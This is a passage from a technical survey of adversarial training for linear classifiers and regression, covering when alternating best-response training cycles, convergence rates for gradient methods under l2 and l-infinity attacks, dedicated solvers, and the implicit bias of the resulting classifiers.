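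The condition requires many weak features and a large penalty. If all weak means equal $\mu$, then $\|\mu'\|_2 = \mu\sqrt d$, which grows as the square root of the number of features. Balcan and colleagues give the growth as order $d$, which overstates how easily the condition is met. With $p = 0.7$, $\sigma = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$, it holds for 10,000 weak features but not for 9,000. It also requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\sigma^2/\big(2(1-p)^2\big)$, about 5.6 here, regardless of the number of features. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the one-feature example cycles for every positive $\lambda$.

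The guaranteed share can also be tiny, about 0.05% of the squared weight in the case with 10,000 weak features and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. But any fixed positive share is enough to rule out convergence. If the weights converged, the distance between successive rounds would tend to zero. The weights on the weak features would then tend to zero by the sign-flip theorem, and so would the whole weight vector, because the weak features carry at least a fixed share of the squared weight. However, Balcan and colleagues prove that the vector's length stays above a positive constant, so the weights cannot converge.

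The sequence of retrained models must end in an exact cycle. The greedy attack $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ depends only on the signs of the weights, and there are finitely many sign patterns. Each pattern determines the next model, because the penalised loss has a single minimiser. Eventually a pattern recurs, and from then on the sequence repeats.

Linear models can also fail to converge when trained against several attackers at once. *Cooperation or Competition* (2023) studies two such training methods, MAX and MSD, and finds that on SVMs and other linear models a single attacker determines every gradient step, which keeps training from converging.

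### The equilibrium that training misses

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues construct it. Flip the features where necessary so that every $\mu_i$ is at least zero. The equilibrium attack is then

$$\delta^*_i = \begin{cases} -y\,\varepsilon & \text{if feature } i \text{ is robust},\\ -y\,\mu_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is non-robust.}\end{cases}$$

The attack shifts robust features by the full radius, which weakens but does not reverse them. It shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero in both classes. The trainer's best reply $w^*$ gives every non-robust feature zero weight and every robust feature a nonnegative weight. The attacker cannot do better against this model, because it already moves every feature with a positive weight as far as it can, and moving a feature with zero weight has no effect.

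In the one-feature example, the equilibrium attack moves the feature by 1, half the allowed radius. This makes the signed feature 0, so the hinge loss is 1 for every weight, and the penalty makes $w = 0$ the best choice.

At $w = 0$ every attack does equal damage, but different attacks produce different training data. If the attacker does nothing, the signed feature stays at 1 and the best refit is $w = 1$. If the attacker moves it by the full 2, the signed feature becomes $-1$ and the best refit is $w = -1$. Only a shift of exactly 1 gives the trainer no reason to change $w$. Balcan and colleagues define the greedy attack with $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$, so it does nothing at $w = 0$. A trainer who starts at the equilibrium weight of 0 therefore moves to 1, then to $-1$, and then into the cycle.

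Balcan and colleagues also prove that all equilibria share the same classifier, which gives no weight to non-robust features. To see why the classifier is unique, suppose $(u, \delta_u)$ and $(v, \delta_v)$ are both equilibria. The equilibrium inequalities imply that all four combinations of these models and attacks have the same loss. So $u$ and $v$ are both best replies to $\delta_u$, and since the best reply is unique, they are equal. The equilibrium attack need not be unique, because an input far enough from the boundary has zero hinge loss under every permitted perturbation, and the attacker can choose any of them.

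Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that no equilibrium exists when neither side may randomise. Balcan and colleagues explain that this result assumes an attacker who perturbs an input only if doing so would change the prediction. Their own attacker raises the loss even on inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

The trainer can find the equilibrium classifier by direct robust minimisation. For any model $w$, write $f(w,\delta)$ for the penalised loss. Then

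$$\max_\delta f(w,\delta) \;\ge\; f(w,\delta^*) \;\ge\; f(w^*,\delta^*) \;=\; \max_\delta f(w^*,\delta),$$

so $w^*$ minimises the robust loss plus the penalty. Balcan and colleagues also prove directly that this minimiser gives non-robust features zero weight. Such a feature raises the signed score by at most $|w_i||\mu_i|$ on average, while its weight lets the attacker lower the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which is at least as much.

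Direct minimisation can use the same full-size attack formula as best-response training without cycling, because it recalculates the attack for each candidate set of weights. Best-response training cycles with this formula because it keeps the attack fixed until the refit is over.

A classifier that ignores non-robust features may not be useful. If every feature is non-robust, the equilibrium is $w = 0$, which does not distinguish between the classes.

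### Experiments

Balcan and colleagues tested both procedures on synthetic data with 2,000 weak Gaussian features, each with mean $0.01y$ and standard deviation 0.01. The first feature matched the label with probability 0.7, and the perturbation radius was 0.02. They trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 1,000, running 50 rounds of training with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. The models were linear, so the team could measure robust accuracy exactly from each point's distance to the decision boundary.

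Under the alternating procedure, the change in the weights from one round to the next kept fluctuating. The model reached 100% standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and 0% robust accuracy. Direct robust minimisation was more stable, and both accuracies reached about 70%. It put much less weight on the weak features, but not zero. Balcan and colleagues attribute the remaining weight to stochastic gradient descent.

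The model has perfect standard accuracy even though its weights keep changing sign. The weights need not all have the same sign in a given round. After the greedy attack, a weak feature has a signed mean of 0.03 if its weight is negative and $-0.01$ if its weight is positive. If both kinds are present, the refit tends to give larger weights to the features whose means are now positive. Balcan and colleagues observed larger positive than negative weights after round 50. The positive weights then prevail on clean data, which would explain the perfect accuracy.

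The robust accuracy of 0% follows from a theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. In their model, a classifier with a standard error rate of $q$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\tfrac{p}{1-p}\,q$ when $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$. The argument carries over to the synthetic data because a shift of 0.02 makes the weak features of one class indistinguishable from those of the other. A model that makes no errors on clean inputs therefore misclassifies every attacked input. The 70% from direct minimisation is the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach on this distribution.

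Balcan and colleagues ran the synthetic experiment with $\lambda = 0.01$, which makes the last term of the non-convergence theorem's condition so large that no value of $p$ satisfies the condition. The experiment therefore does not test the theorem, but it is evidence that the weights can keep moving in cases the theorem does not cover.

They also trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, using 8,000 training and 1,500 test images. Both procedures took five gradient steps per round. With $\varepsilon = 64/255$, about a quarter of the pixel range, robust accuracy at round 10 was about 20% for the alternating procedure and 80% for direct minimisation. The squared change in the alternating procedure's weights fluctuated around 0.3 per round, almost three times the level under direct minimisation. At $\varepsilon = 96/255$, the alternating procedure reached 0% robust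 accuracy and direct minimisation about 50%. At $128/255$, both were at 0%. A larger radius turns more pixels into non-robust features, which leaves fewer robust features for even direct minimisation to use.

### How far the result reaches

The sign-flip theorem depends on the features being independent. Suppose the signed input is $(1+n,\; 0.1+n)$, where the shared noise $n$ is $5$ or $-5$ with equal probability, and let $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The second feature is non-robust because its mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise. Fitting on clean data gives weights of about $(1.1, -1.1)$. The attack moves the two means to 0.8 and 0.3, and refitting gives $(2, -2)$. Since no sign has changed, the next attack is the same as the last, and training has converged. The resulting classifier labels every attacked input correctly, even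 though it relies on a non-robust feature.

Xu, Li and colleagues, in *AT-Field*, criticise the game analysis of Balcan and colleagues because neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly related, as are the features inside a deep network. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* treats the analysis more favourably and compares the linear trainer, which wrongly fits non-robust features, to deep networks that memorise such features when they overfit. This analogy does not follow from the theorems.

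Balcan and colleagues define a non-robust feature using only the class means. They point out that a feature's two class distributions can have the same mean but differ so much in shape that no permitted perturbation makes them alike. Their definition counts such a feature as non-robust, although a non-linear classifier could use it safely. The assumption of symmetric means is also restrictive, because it places the midpoint between the classes at zero for every feature, which removes the need for an offset.

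The theorems also assume that both players find their exact best reply in every round, so they do not cover training with a single gradient step per attack, where the two procedures had similar robust accuracy on MNIST. They also do not cover a trainer who refits on the attacks from all earlier rounds, because the trainer in the theorems uses only those from the latest round.

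## Which training procedures do converge on linear models, and how fast?

A trainer who refits an SVM after every attack can cycle forever, but one who takes a small gradient step instead is running a well-understood method on the robust loss itself. To see why, let $\delta$ be the greedy attack against the current weights $w$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the attacked loss $L_\delta$ at $w$, with $\delta$ held fixed. For a linear model and any other weights $v$,

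$$L_{\text{rob}}(v) \;\ge\; L_\delta(v) \;\ge\; L_\delta(w) + g^\top(v-w) \;=\; L_{\text{rob}}(w) + g^\top(v-w).$$

The first inequality holds because $\delta$ is only one of the attacks permitted against $v$, and the second because $L_\delta$ is convex. The equality holds because $\delta$ is the worst attack against $w$. A vector $g$ with this property is called a subgradient of the robust loss, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the graph at $w$ and never rises above the graph. Charles and colleagues derive this from Danskin's theorem, a general result about the slopes of maxima.

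A gradient step uses only the slope of $L_\delta$ at $w$, which matches the slope of the robust loss there. A full refit instead moves to the minimum of $L_\delta$, where the two losses can differ greatly.

### What small steps guarantee

In the one-feature SVM example, the robust hinge loss was $1 - w + 2|w|$, with its minimum at $w = 0$. Its slope is 1 for positive weights and $-3$ for negative ones. Without the weight penalty, gradient descent from $w = \tfrac13$ with step size $\eta = 0.1$ takes the weight through 0.233, 0.133, 0.033 and $-0.067$, then back to 0.233. The weight still cycles, but over a much smaller range. In general, it ends up between $-\eta$ and $3\eta$, where the robust loss is at most $1 + 3\eta$. Smaller steps bring the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, whereas the refitted SVM kept returning to losses of $\tfrac43$ and 4.

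The general argument tracks the distance to a minimiser $w^*$. If no subgradient is longer than $G$, then expanding the square and applying the subgradient inequality gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|w_t-w^*\|_2^2 - 2\eta_t\big(L_{\text{rob}}(w_t)-L_{\text{rob}}(w^*)\big) + \eta_t^2G^2.$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps from a starting distance of $R$ yields

$$\min_{t<T} L_{\text{rob}}(w_t) - L_{\text{rob}}(w^*) \;\le\; \frac{R^2 + G^2\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2}{2\sum_{t<T}\eta_t}.$$

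With a constant step size $\eta$, the right side tends to $G^2\eta/2$, so training gets near the minimum but may not reach it. With steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the right side tends to zero at a rate of about $\ln T/\sqrt T$. A fixed step of $R/(G\sqrt T)$ removes the logarithm but requires knowing $T$ in advance. If the steps shrink like $1/t$, their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, and the weights themselves converge to a minimiser.

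These bounds apply to the lowest loss reached so far, which may not be the latest loss. They also assume that a minimiser $w^*$ exists. The logistic loss has no minimiser on data that remain separable under attack, but the same inequality holds with any fixed $v$ in place of $w^*$.

The size of $G$ depends on the attacker. For the hinge and logistic losses it is at most $\max_i\|x_i\|_2 + \varepsilon$ under $\ell_2$ attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on $d$ features it can be as large as $\max_i\|x_i\|_2 + \varepsilon\sqrt d$, because the attacker can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once.

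### A perceptron that stops

On separable data, gradient adversarial training can do much better than the general theoretical guarantees. Let $\gamma$ be the largest $\ell_2$ margin of any linear classifier on the clean data, and suppose that $\varepsilon < \gamma$ and that every input has length at most 1. Charles and colleagues begin with an adversarial version of the perceptron, a classical algorithm that changes the weights only when it misclassifies an example.

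The trainer starts at $w = 0$ and draws one example $(x, y)$ at a time. If $y\,w^\top x > \varepsilon\|w\|_2$, no permitted perturbation can bring the example to the boundary, and the trainer does nothing. Otherwise the trainer adds the attacked example, multiplied by its label, to the weights:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + yx - \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2},$$

where the last term is zero if $w = 0$. This is a subgradient step of size 1 on the loss $\max(0,\, -y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_2)$. The claim is that the trainer makes at most

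$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

updates, after which the margin is at least $\varepsilon$ on every training example.

For the proof, let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that attains the margin $\gamma$, so that $y\,u^\top x \ge \gamma$ for every example. Each update raises $u^\top w$ by

$$y\,u^\top x - \varepsilon\,\frac{u^\top w}{\|w\|_2} \;\ge\; \gamma - \varepsilon,$$

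so after $k$ updates $u^\top w \ge k(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. Meanwhile, the squared length of the weights changes from $\|w\|_2^2$ to

$$\|w\|_2^2 + 2\big(y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_2\big) + \Big\|yx - \varepsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_2^2 + (1+\varepsilon)^2.$$

The middle term is at most zero because the trainer updates only when $y\,w^\top x \le \varepsilon\|w\|_2$. After $k$ updates the length is therefore at most $\sqrt k\,(1+\varepsilon)$. Since $u$ has length 1, $u^\top w$ cannot exceed the length of $w$, which gives

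$$k(\gamma-\varepsilon) \;\le\; \sqrt k\,(1+\varepsilon),$$

and solving for $k$ gives the bound. Once no example triggers an update, every example satisfies $y\,w^\top x > \varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is the claimed margin.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound is 25 updates at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 841 at $\varepsilon = 0.45$. For $\varepsilon \ge \gamma$, the procedure never stops, because no classifier has a margin above $\gamma$. The bound applies only to updates, and the trainer may examine many more examples that are already safe.

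### Logistic regression under $\ell_2$ attacks

Logistic regression never stops updating, since every example always has some loss. For this case Charles and colleagues prove a rate for gradient adversarial training on the whole training set. The trainer starts at zero, takes a first step of size 1, and then uses any constant step size $\eta$ up to

$$\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon} + (1+\varepsilon)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

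After $t$ steps,

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w_t) \;\le\; \frac1t + \frac{1}{\eta\,(t-1)}\left(\frac14 + \frac{\ln^2 t}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

The loss thus falls at a rate of $\ln^2(t)/t$, much faster than the general $1/\sqrt t$ rate. The general rate covers losses that may have kinks anywhere, whereas the robust logistic loss under $\ell_2$ attacks has only one, at $w = 0$. As in the perceptron proof, every step increases the weights' component along $u$, so the weights stay away from zero after the first step. Away from zero, the loss has bounded curvature, so small enough steps always lower it.

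The rest of the proof compares the trainer's weights with $v = \frac{\ln t}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\,u$. Every example has an attacked score of at least $\ln t$ under $v$, so the robust loss of $v$ is at most $1/t$. Because training starts near the origin, the bound also includes a term proportional to the squared length of $v$, which produces the $\ln^2 t$.

Once the robust loss drops to $\ln(2)/n$, every example has a loss of at most $\ln 2$, so all of them are classified correctly under attack and the margin is at least $\varepsilon$. The number of steps needed is polynomial, roughly $n/\big(\eta(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2\big)$ ignoring logarithmic factors. As the radius $\varepsilon$ approaches the margin $\gamma$, the permitted step size shrinks in proportion to $\gamma-\varepsilon$, so the total grows more like $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)^3$.

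A polynomial number of steps can still be large. For 100 examples with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the formula guarantees margin $\varepsilon$ only after about 1.7 million steps, whereas the perceptron needs at most 25 updates. The difference comes from using a small average loss to guarantee something about each example.

A similar bound holds, with high probability, when the trainer draws a single random example per step and reports the average of all the weight vectors so far. In experiments on a synthetic data set and the Iris flower measurements, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.25 and 0.75, both versions quickly reached a margin of $\varepsilon$ and then improved slowly. They even lowered the ordinary training loss faster than ordinary gradient descent did.

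### Is the attack or the gradient step responsible?

Neither is enough alone, according to two lower bounds by Charles and colleagues. One concerns a trainer who refits after each attack and may return any linear classifier that correctly classifies all the clean data and all past attacked points. Such a classifier always exists, because the maximum-margin classifier separates every attacked point with a margin of at least $\gamma-\varepsilon$.

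The data set has just two points, $\gamma e_1$ with label 1 and $-\gamma e_1$ with label $-1$, where $e_1$ is the first coordinate direction in $d$ dimensions. The best classifier is $e_1$ itself. Suppose instead that the trainer's choice in round $t$ is

$$w_t = \big(a,\; \sqrt{1-a^2}\;v_t\big), \qquad a = \frac{m}{\gamma},$$

where $v_t$ is a unit vector in the other $d-1$ dimensions. Its margin on the clean data is exactly $m$, which may be well below $\varepsilon$. The attack on an earlier classifier $w_i$ moved the positive point to $\gamma e_1 - \varepsilon w_i$, and $w_t$ gives this point a score of

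$$m - \varepsilon\big(a^2 + (1-a^2)\,v_t^\top v_i\big).$$

The score is positive as long as

$$v_t^\top v_i \;<\; \theta = \frac{m(\gamma^2 - m\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(\gamma^2-m^2)},$$

and by symmetry the negative point is then correct too. So the trainer can continue with margin $m$ for as many rounds as there are unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all stay below $\theta$. Such a set is called a spherical code. In high dimensions random directions are nearly perpendicular, and the largest code grows exponentially with $d$. For $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $m = 0.25$, $\theta$ is about 0.47, and in 1,001 dimensions the trainer can spend more than $10^{23}$ rounds at half the desired margin.

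The theorem describes a worst case over the trainer's choices. An SVM that maximises the margin would find $e_1$ in the first round. The theorem therefore shows that a trainer can fit every attack seen so far without soon producing a robust classifier, but it does not show that refitting fails in general.

The other lower bound concerns gradient descent without an attacker. Take one example $x = (1, 0)$ with label 1, and start logistic regression from $w = (0, c)$ with steps of size 1. The second weight never changes, because the second feature is zero, and the first weight after $t$ steps is at most $\ln(t+1)$. To reach a margin of $\varepsilon$ the first weight must grow to $\varepsilon c/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, so the trainer needs at least

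$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon c}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}\right) - 1$$

steps. Charles and colleagues' theorem has the larger exponent $c/(1-\varepsilon)$, which their proof does not support, but the dependence on $c$ is exponential either way.

With $c = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the corrected bound is over 900 million steps. Gradient adversarial training takes 13 steps from the same starting point with the same step size. The attack adds a term, $-\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$, that pulls the weights towards the origin, which shrinks the useless second weight while the first one grows. The comparison relies on a bad starting point, since ordinary gradient descent from $w = 0$ moves in the best direction immediately.

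### $\ell_\infty$ attacks and large steps

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the robust loss has a kink wherever any weight is zero. Training keeps pushing the weights on non-robust features back across zero, so the argument that training moves away from the kink for good no longer applies.

Feng and Paudice nevertheless prove that, with any constant step size, the robust logistic loss falls at a rate of about $1/t$, up to powers of $\ln t$, on any fixed data set separable under attack. They show that the component of the weights along the best robust direction grows at least like $\ln t$, while the rest of the weight vector grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$. The attacked scores therefore grow nearly in proportion to $\ln t$, which gives the rate because the logistic loss decays exponentially in the scores.

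They also prove a seemingly opposite result. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2 and every time budget $T > 64/\varepsilon$, there is a data set on which the robust loss after $T$ steps exceeds a positive constant depending only on $\varepsilon$, whatever the step size.

The data set is a single example with label 1:

$$x = \Big(2,\; \tfrac1q,\; \dots,\; \tfrac1q\Big), \qquad q = 4T^2, \quad \text{with } q^2 \text{ small features.}$$

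Its Euclidean length is $\sqrt5$ for every $T$. The small features are non-robust because $1/q < \varepsilon$, so the best robust classifier uses only the first feature. Training starts at $w = 0$, where the attack $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is zero, so the first step puts a positive weight of $\eta/(2q)$ on every small feature.

From then on, each step changes the first weight by $\eta\lambda(2-\varepsilon)$ and each small weight by

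$$\eta\lambda\Big(\frac1q - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\Big).$$

The factor $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, near 1 when the attacked example has a very negative score and near 0 when the score is very positive. The attack on a small feature is far larger than the feature, so a slightly positive weight on that feature jumps to about $-\eta\varepsilon$, then back to slightly above zero, and so on.

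If the steps are large, these oscillations greatly lower the attacked score. Each of the $q^2$ small weights may be tiny, but the attacker can exploit all of them at once. Together they lower the attacked score by at least $\eta\varepsilon T^2/2$, while the first feature raises it by at most $4\eta T$. If the steps are small, the oscillations matter less, but the first weight does not have time to grow.

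For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $T = 1000$, the two cases are separated by a step size of about 0.0001. With a larger step size, the robust loss after 1,000 steps is more than 24, by the proof. With a smaller one, the attacked score cannot exceed 0.39, so the loss stays above 0.51. The loss starts at 0.69, when all weights are zero, so no constant step size lowers it much in 1,000 steps.

The constant in the theorem is much weaker, $\ln(1 + \varepsilon/192)$, or about 0.005 at $\varepsilon = 1$, because it must hold for budgets barely above $64/\varepsilon$. The size of the example is a more serious concern, since it has 16 trillion features for $T = 1000$.

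The two results are consistent because the data set in the second is chosen after the number of steps is fixed. The $1/t$ rate omits a factor that depends on the data, and for the data set built so that 1,000 steps are not enough, this factor is so large that the bound is uninformative until later. If training continues on that data set, the first weight keeps growing, $\lambda$ shrinks, the oscillations shrink with it, and the loss goes to zero. The loss therefore becomes small on every such data set, but no single number of steps is enough for all of them.

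Charles and colleagues' bound for $\ell_2$ attacks depends on the length of the inputs, the margin and the radius, but not on the number of features. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks with constant steps, no bound can depend on these quantities alone, because in the $\ell_\infty$ construction the length stays at $\sqrt5$ and the robust margin at $2-\varepsilon$ as $T$ grows.

On the same example, the loss also rises infinitely often. Late in training, a small weight that goes from positive to negative and back usually returns slightly higher. The first weight also grows over these two steps, but the $q^2$ small increases help the attacker more than the larger first weight helps the classifier, so at least one of the two steps raises the loss. Occasionally two downward steps come in a row, and the small weights lose what they had accumulated.

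Ordinary logistic regression behaves better. Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu proved in 2024, as Feng and Paudice recall, that its loss eventually decreases at every step and that a large step size tuned to $T$ reduces the loss to about $1/T^2$.

### Least squares, one random example at a time

For regression with squared loss, the robust loss during training can be calculated almost exactly when there are many features. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies stochastic gradient descent where each step uses a fresh Gaussian example with an adversarial $\ell_2$ perturbation. As the dimension $d$ grows, the random fluctuations average out, and the robust loss follows the solution of a system of differential equations. Over a number of steps proportional to $d$, the gap between the two is smaller than a constant times $d^{-\kappa}$ for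 any $\kappa < \tfrac12$, with very high probability.

Let $r = y - w^\top x$ be the prediction error on a clean input, and let $s$ be its root mean square. The worst attack increases the size of the error by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Since $r$ is Gaussian, its average size is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the robust loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2 \;=\; \tfrac12 s^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;s\,\|w\|_2 + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

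Sabelli shows that the average step is the same as in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on $\|w\|_2^2$, except that the learning rate and the penalty change during training. With $\rho = \|w\|_2/s$, they are

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\Big(1 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\rho\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\rho}{1+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\rho}.$$

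While the errors are large compared with the weights, the penalty dominates. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate rises, although under the general theory the rate should fall near a minimum.

This helps explain why no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights get closer to the minimiser at every step. Each random step changes the squared distance to the minimiser by an average-progress term proportional to $\eta$ and a noise term proportional to $\eta^2$. Near the minimiser, the progress term vanishes but the noise term does not, because the attacker causes an error of at least $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ on every example even if the clean fit is perfect. In ordinary least squares without label noise, both terms vanish, and a constant rate below a fixed threshold works.

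An example with one feature shows the difference. Let $y = x$ with $x$ standard Gaussian and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The robust loss then has its minimum at $w = 1$, which fits the clean data perfectly. But when the weight $w is just below 1, the next step moves it by about $0.5\,\eta\,(|x| - 0.5)$ no matter how close it is to 1, so it can settle there only if the step size $\eta$ shrinks.

Sabelli also derives the Polyak step size, the rate that brings the weights closest to the minimiser at each step. It is half the largest rate at which the distance still decreases, and it goes to zero at the minimiser. A trainer cannot use it directly because it requires knowing the minimiser, but it indicates how a practical schedule should behave. The result concerns monotone progress, and the process may still level off under a constant rate. If $\rho$ converges, the limiting weights are those of ridge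 regression with the corresponding penalty $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$.

### Solvers that use the formula

The difficulties with step sizes come from treating the robust loss as an arbitrary non-smooth function. For linear models, the points where the loss is not differentiable are known, and the dedicated solvers of Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues use this knowledge by adding variables to the problem.

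For classification, an extra variable $s$ can stand in for the norm:

$$\min_{w,\,s}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f\big(-y_i\,w^\top x_i + \varepsilon s\big) \quad\text{subject to } \|w\|_* \le s.$$

At the solution, $s$ equals $\|w\|_*$, so this is the same problem as before. With the logistic loss, the objective is now smooth, and the non-differentiable norm appears only in the constraint. The solver runs projected gradient descent on $w$ and $s$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the projection onto the constraint subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every weight and sets any weight that would change sign to zero.

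In Feng and Paudice's example, if training starts from zero, the projection removes all the small weights in every round, so they never oscillate. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a step size of $\tfrac23$, the robust loss is about 0.003 after 1,000 steps, whereas gradient adversarial training cannot get below 0.51 on the same data with any constant step size.

For regression, the key is an identity for the square of a sum of nonnegative numbers:

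$$(a_0 + a_1 + \dots + a_d)^2 \;=\; \min_{p}\; \sum_{j=0}^{d} \frac{a_j^2}{p_j}, \qquad p_j > 0,\quad \sum_j p_j = 1.$$

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $a_0$ is the size of the clean error on an example and $a_j = \varepsilon|w_j|$. With the shares $p_j$ fixed, the problem is a weighted ridge regression, which the solver can solve directly. It then updates the shares in proportion to the $a_j$ and repeats.

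This alternation resembles best-response training in that each step solves one half of the problem exactly while the other half stays fixed. But here both halves minimise the same function, so the robust loss can never rise from one round to the next. The method needs no learning rate, but it must solve a linear system in every round.

| Procedure | Assumption | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
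| Refit with any zero-error separator of all past attacks | $\ell_2$ attacks, $\varepsilon < \gamma$ | A separator exists in every round | Can stay below margin $\varepsilon$ for exponentially many rounds in $d$ |
| Subgradient steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ | Convex robust loss with a minimiser, bounded subgradients | Best loss so far approaches the minimum at about $\ln t/\sqrt t$ | Bound can grow with $\sqrt d$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks |
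| Adversarial perceptron | $\ell_2$ attacks, $\varepsilon < \gamma$, inputs no longer than 1 | Stops after at most $\big(\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\big)^2$ updates | Never stops if $\varepsilon \ge \gamma$ |
| Gradient adversarial training, logistic loss, small steps | As for the perceptron | Robust loss falls like $\ln^2(t)/t$ | Permitted step size shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma$ |
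| Gradient adversarial training, logistic loss, any constant step | $\ell_\infty$ attacks, data separable under attack | Robust loss falls like $1/t$ on fixed data, up to powers of $\ln t$ | No rate covers all data sets; the loss can rise infinitely often |
| Stochastic gradient descent, squared loss | $\ell_2$ attacks, fresh Gaussian data, large $d$ | Loss follows a computable curve | No constant rate guarantees progress towards the minimiser at every step |
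| Projected gradient with an extra variable | Linear model, smooth convex loss | Robust loss approaches its minimum without oscillating at the kinks | Needs an explicit formula for the worst attack |
| Repeated ridge regression | Linear model, squared loss | Robust loss never rises | Each round requires solving a linear system |

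## What do linear models converge to, and is the result robust?

If the data stay separable under attack, the robust loss usually tends to zero along many directions of the weights, so the loss alone does not determine which classifier training will produce. A training procedure's tendency to converge to a particular one of these directions is called its implicit bias. Soudry and colleagues proved that, without an attacker, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin.

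### $\ell_2$ attacks change the speed but not the direction

An $\ell_2$ attacker lowers every signed score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Among weight vectors of length 1, this subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every classifier's margin, so the attack doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient-based adversarial training converges to this direction. The result holds for the exponential loss $e^{-y\,w^\top x}$, a small constant step size and any $\varepsilon$ below the largest margin $\gamma$, assuming that the examples nearest the boundary span the whole input space.

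Adversarial training changes the speed of convergence. After $t$ steps the weights have a length of about $\ln t/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$, while their component perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded. The distance to the limiting direction is therefore roughly proportional to $(\gamma-\varepsilon)/\ln t$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this improves on ordinary training only by a constant factor. But if the number of steps $T$ is known in advance, $\varepsilon$ can be chosen so that $\gamma-\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt T$. The distance after $T$ steps is then about $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\ln T$ for ordinary training. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, getting within 0.05 of the limit takes 400 steps instead of 485 million.

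Li and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary gradient descent on four points in the plane, with $\varepsilon = 0.95\gamma$. Over 25,000 steps, adversarial training approached the maximum-margin direction much faster, even though its step size was a tenth as large. Setting $\varepsilon$ this close to $\gamma$ requires knowing $\gamma$, the margin that training is supposed to find. The final classifier from adversarial training is also no more robust than the one ordinary training would eventually reach.

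### $\ell_\infty$ attacks change the direction

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the score drops by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which differs between weight vectors of the same Euclidean length. Training then converges to the robust maximum-margin direction,

$$u_\varepsilon = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\; \min_i\; \big(y_i\,w^\top x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

If each training point is replaced by a box that extends $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate direction, the limit is the boundary that keeps the greatest Euclidean distance from all the boxes.

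Feng and Paudice give an example with two points, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, both labelled 1. The point $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ always has the lower score, so for $\varepsilon$ up to $\tfrac14$ the robust direction is proportional to $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon,\; \tfrac14-\varepsilon)$. Without an attack, the direction is $(2,1)$. At $\varepsilon = \tfrac14$, the attacker can reduce the second feature of the lower-scoring point to zero, and the direction becomes $(1,0)$.

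Li and colleagues proved convergence to $u_\varepsilon$ with small steps, at a rate corresponding to a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$. Feng and Paudice proved it for every constant step size and improved the rate to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. Their two-point example shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. At $\varepsilon = \tfrac14$ the second feature no longer helps with the lower point but still helps with the other one, so training keeps increasing its weight. The first weight grows like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$, and the second divided by the first is the distance to $(1,0)$. By this formula the distance is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

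For any $\varepsilon$ below the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, adversarial training converges to a classifier that classifies every training point correctly under any $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$, while ordinary training may converge to one that does not. This result does not establish robustness on new inputs.

### When the optimiser does not match the attack

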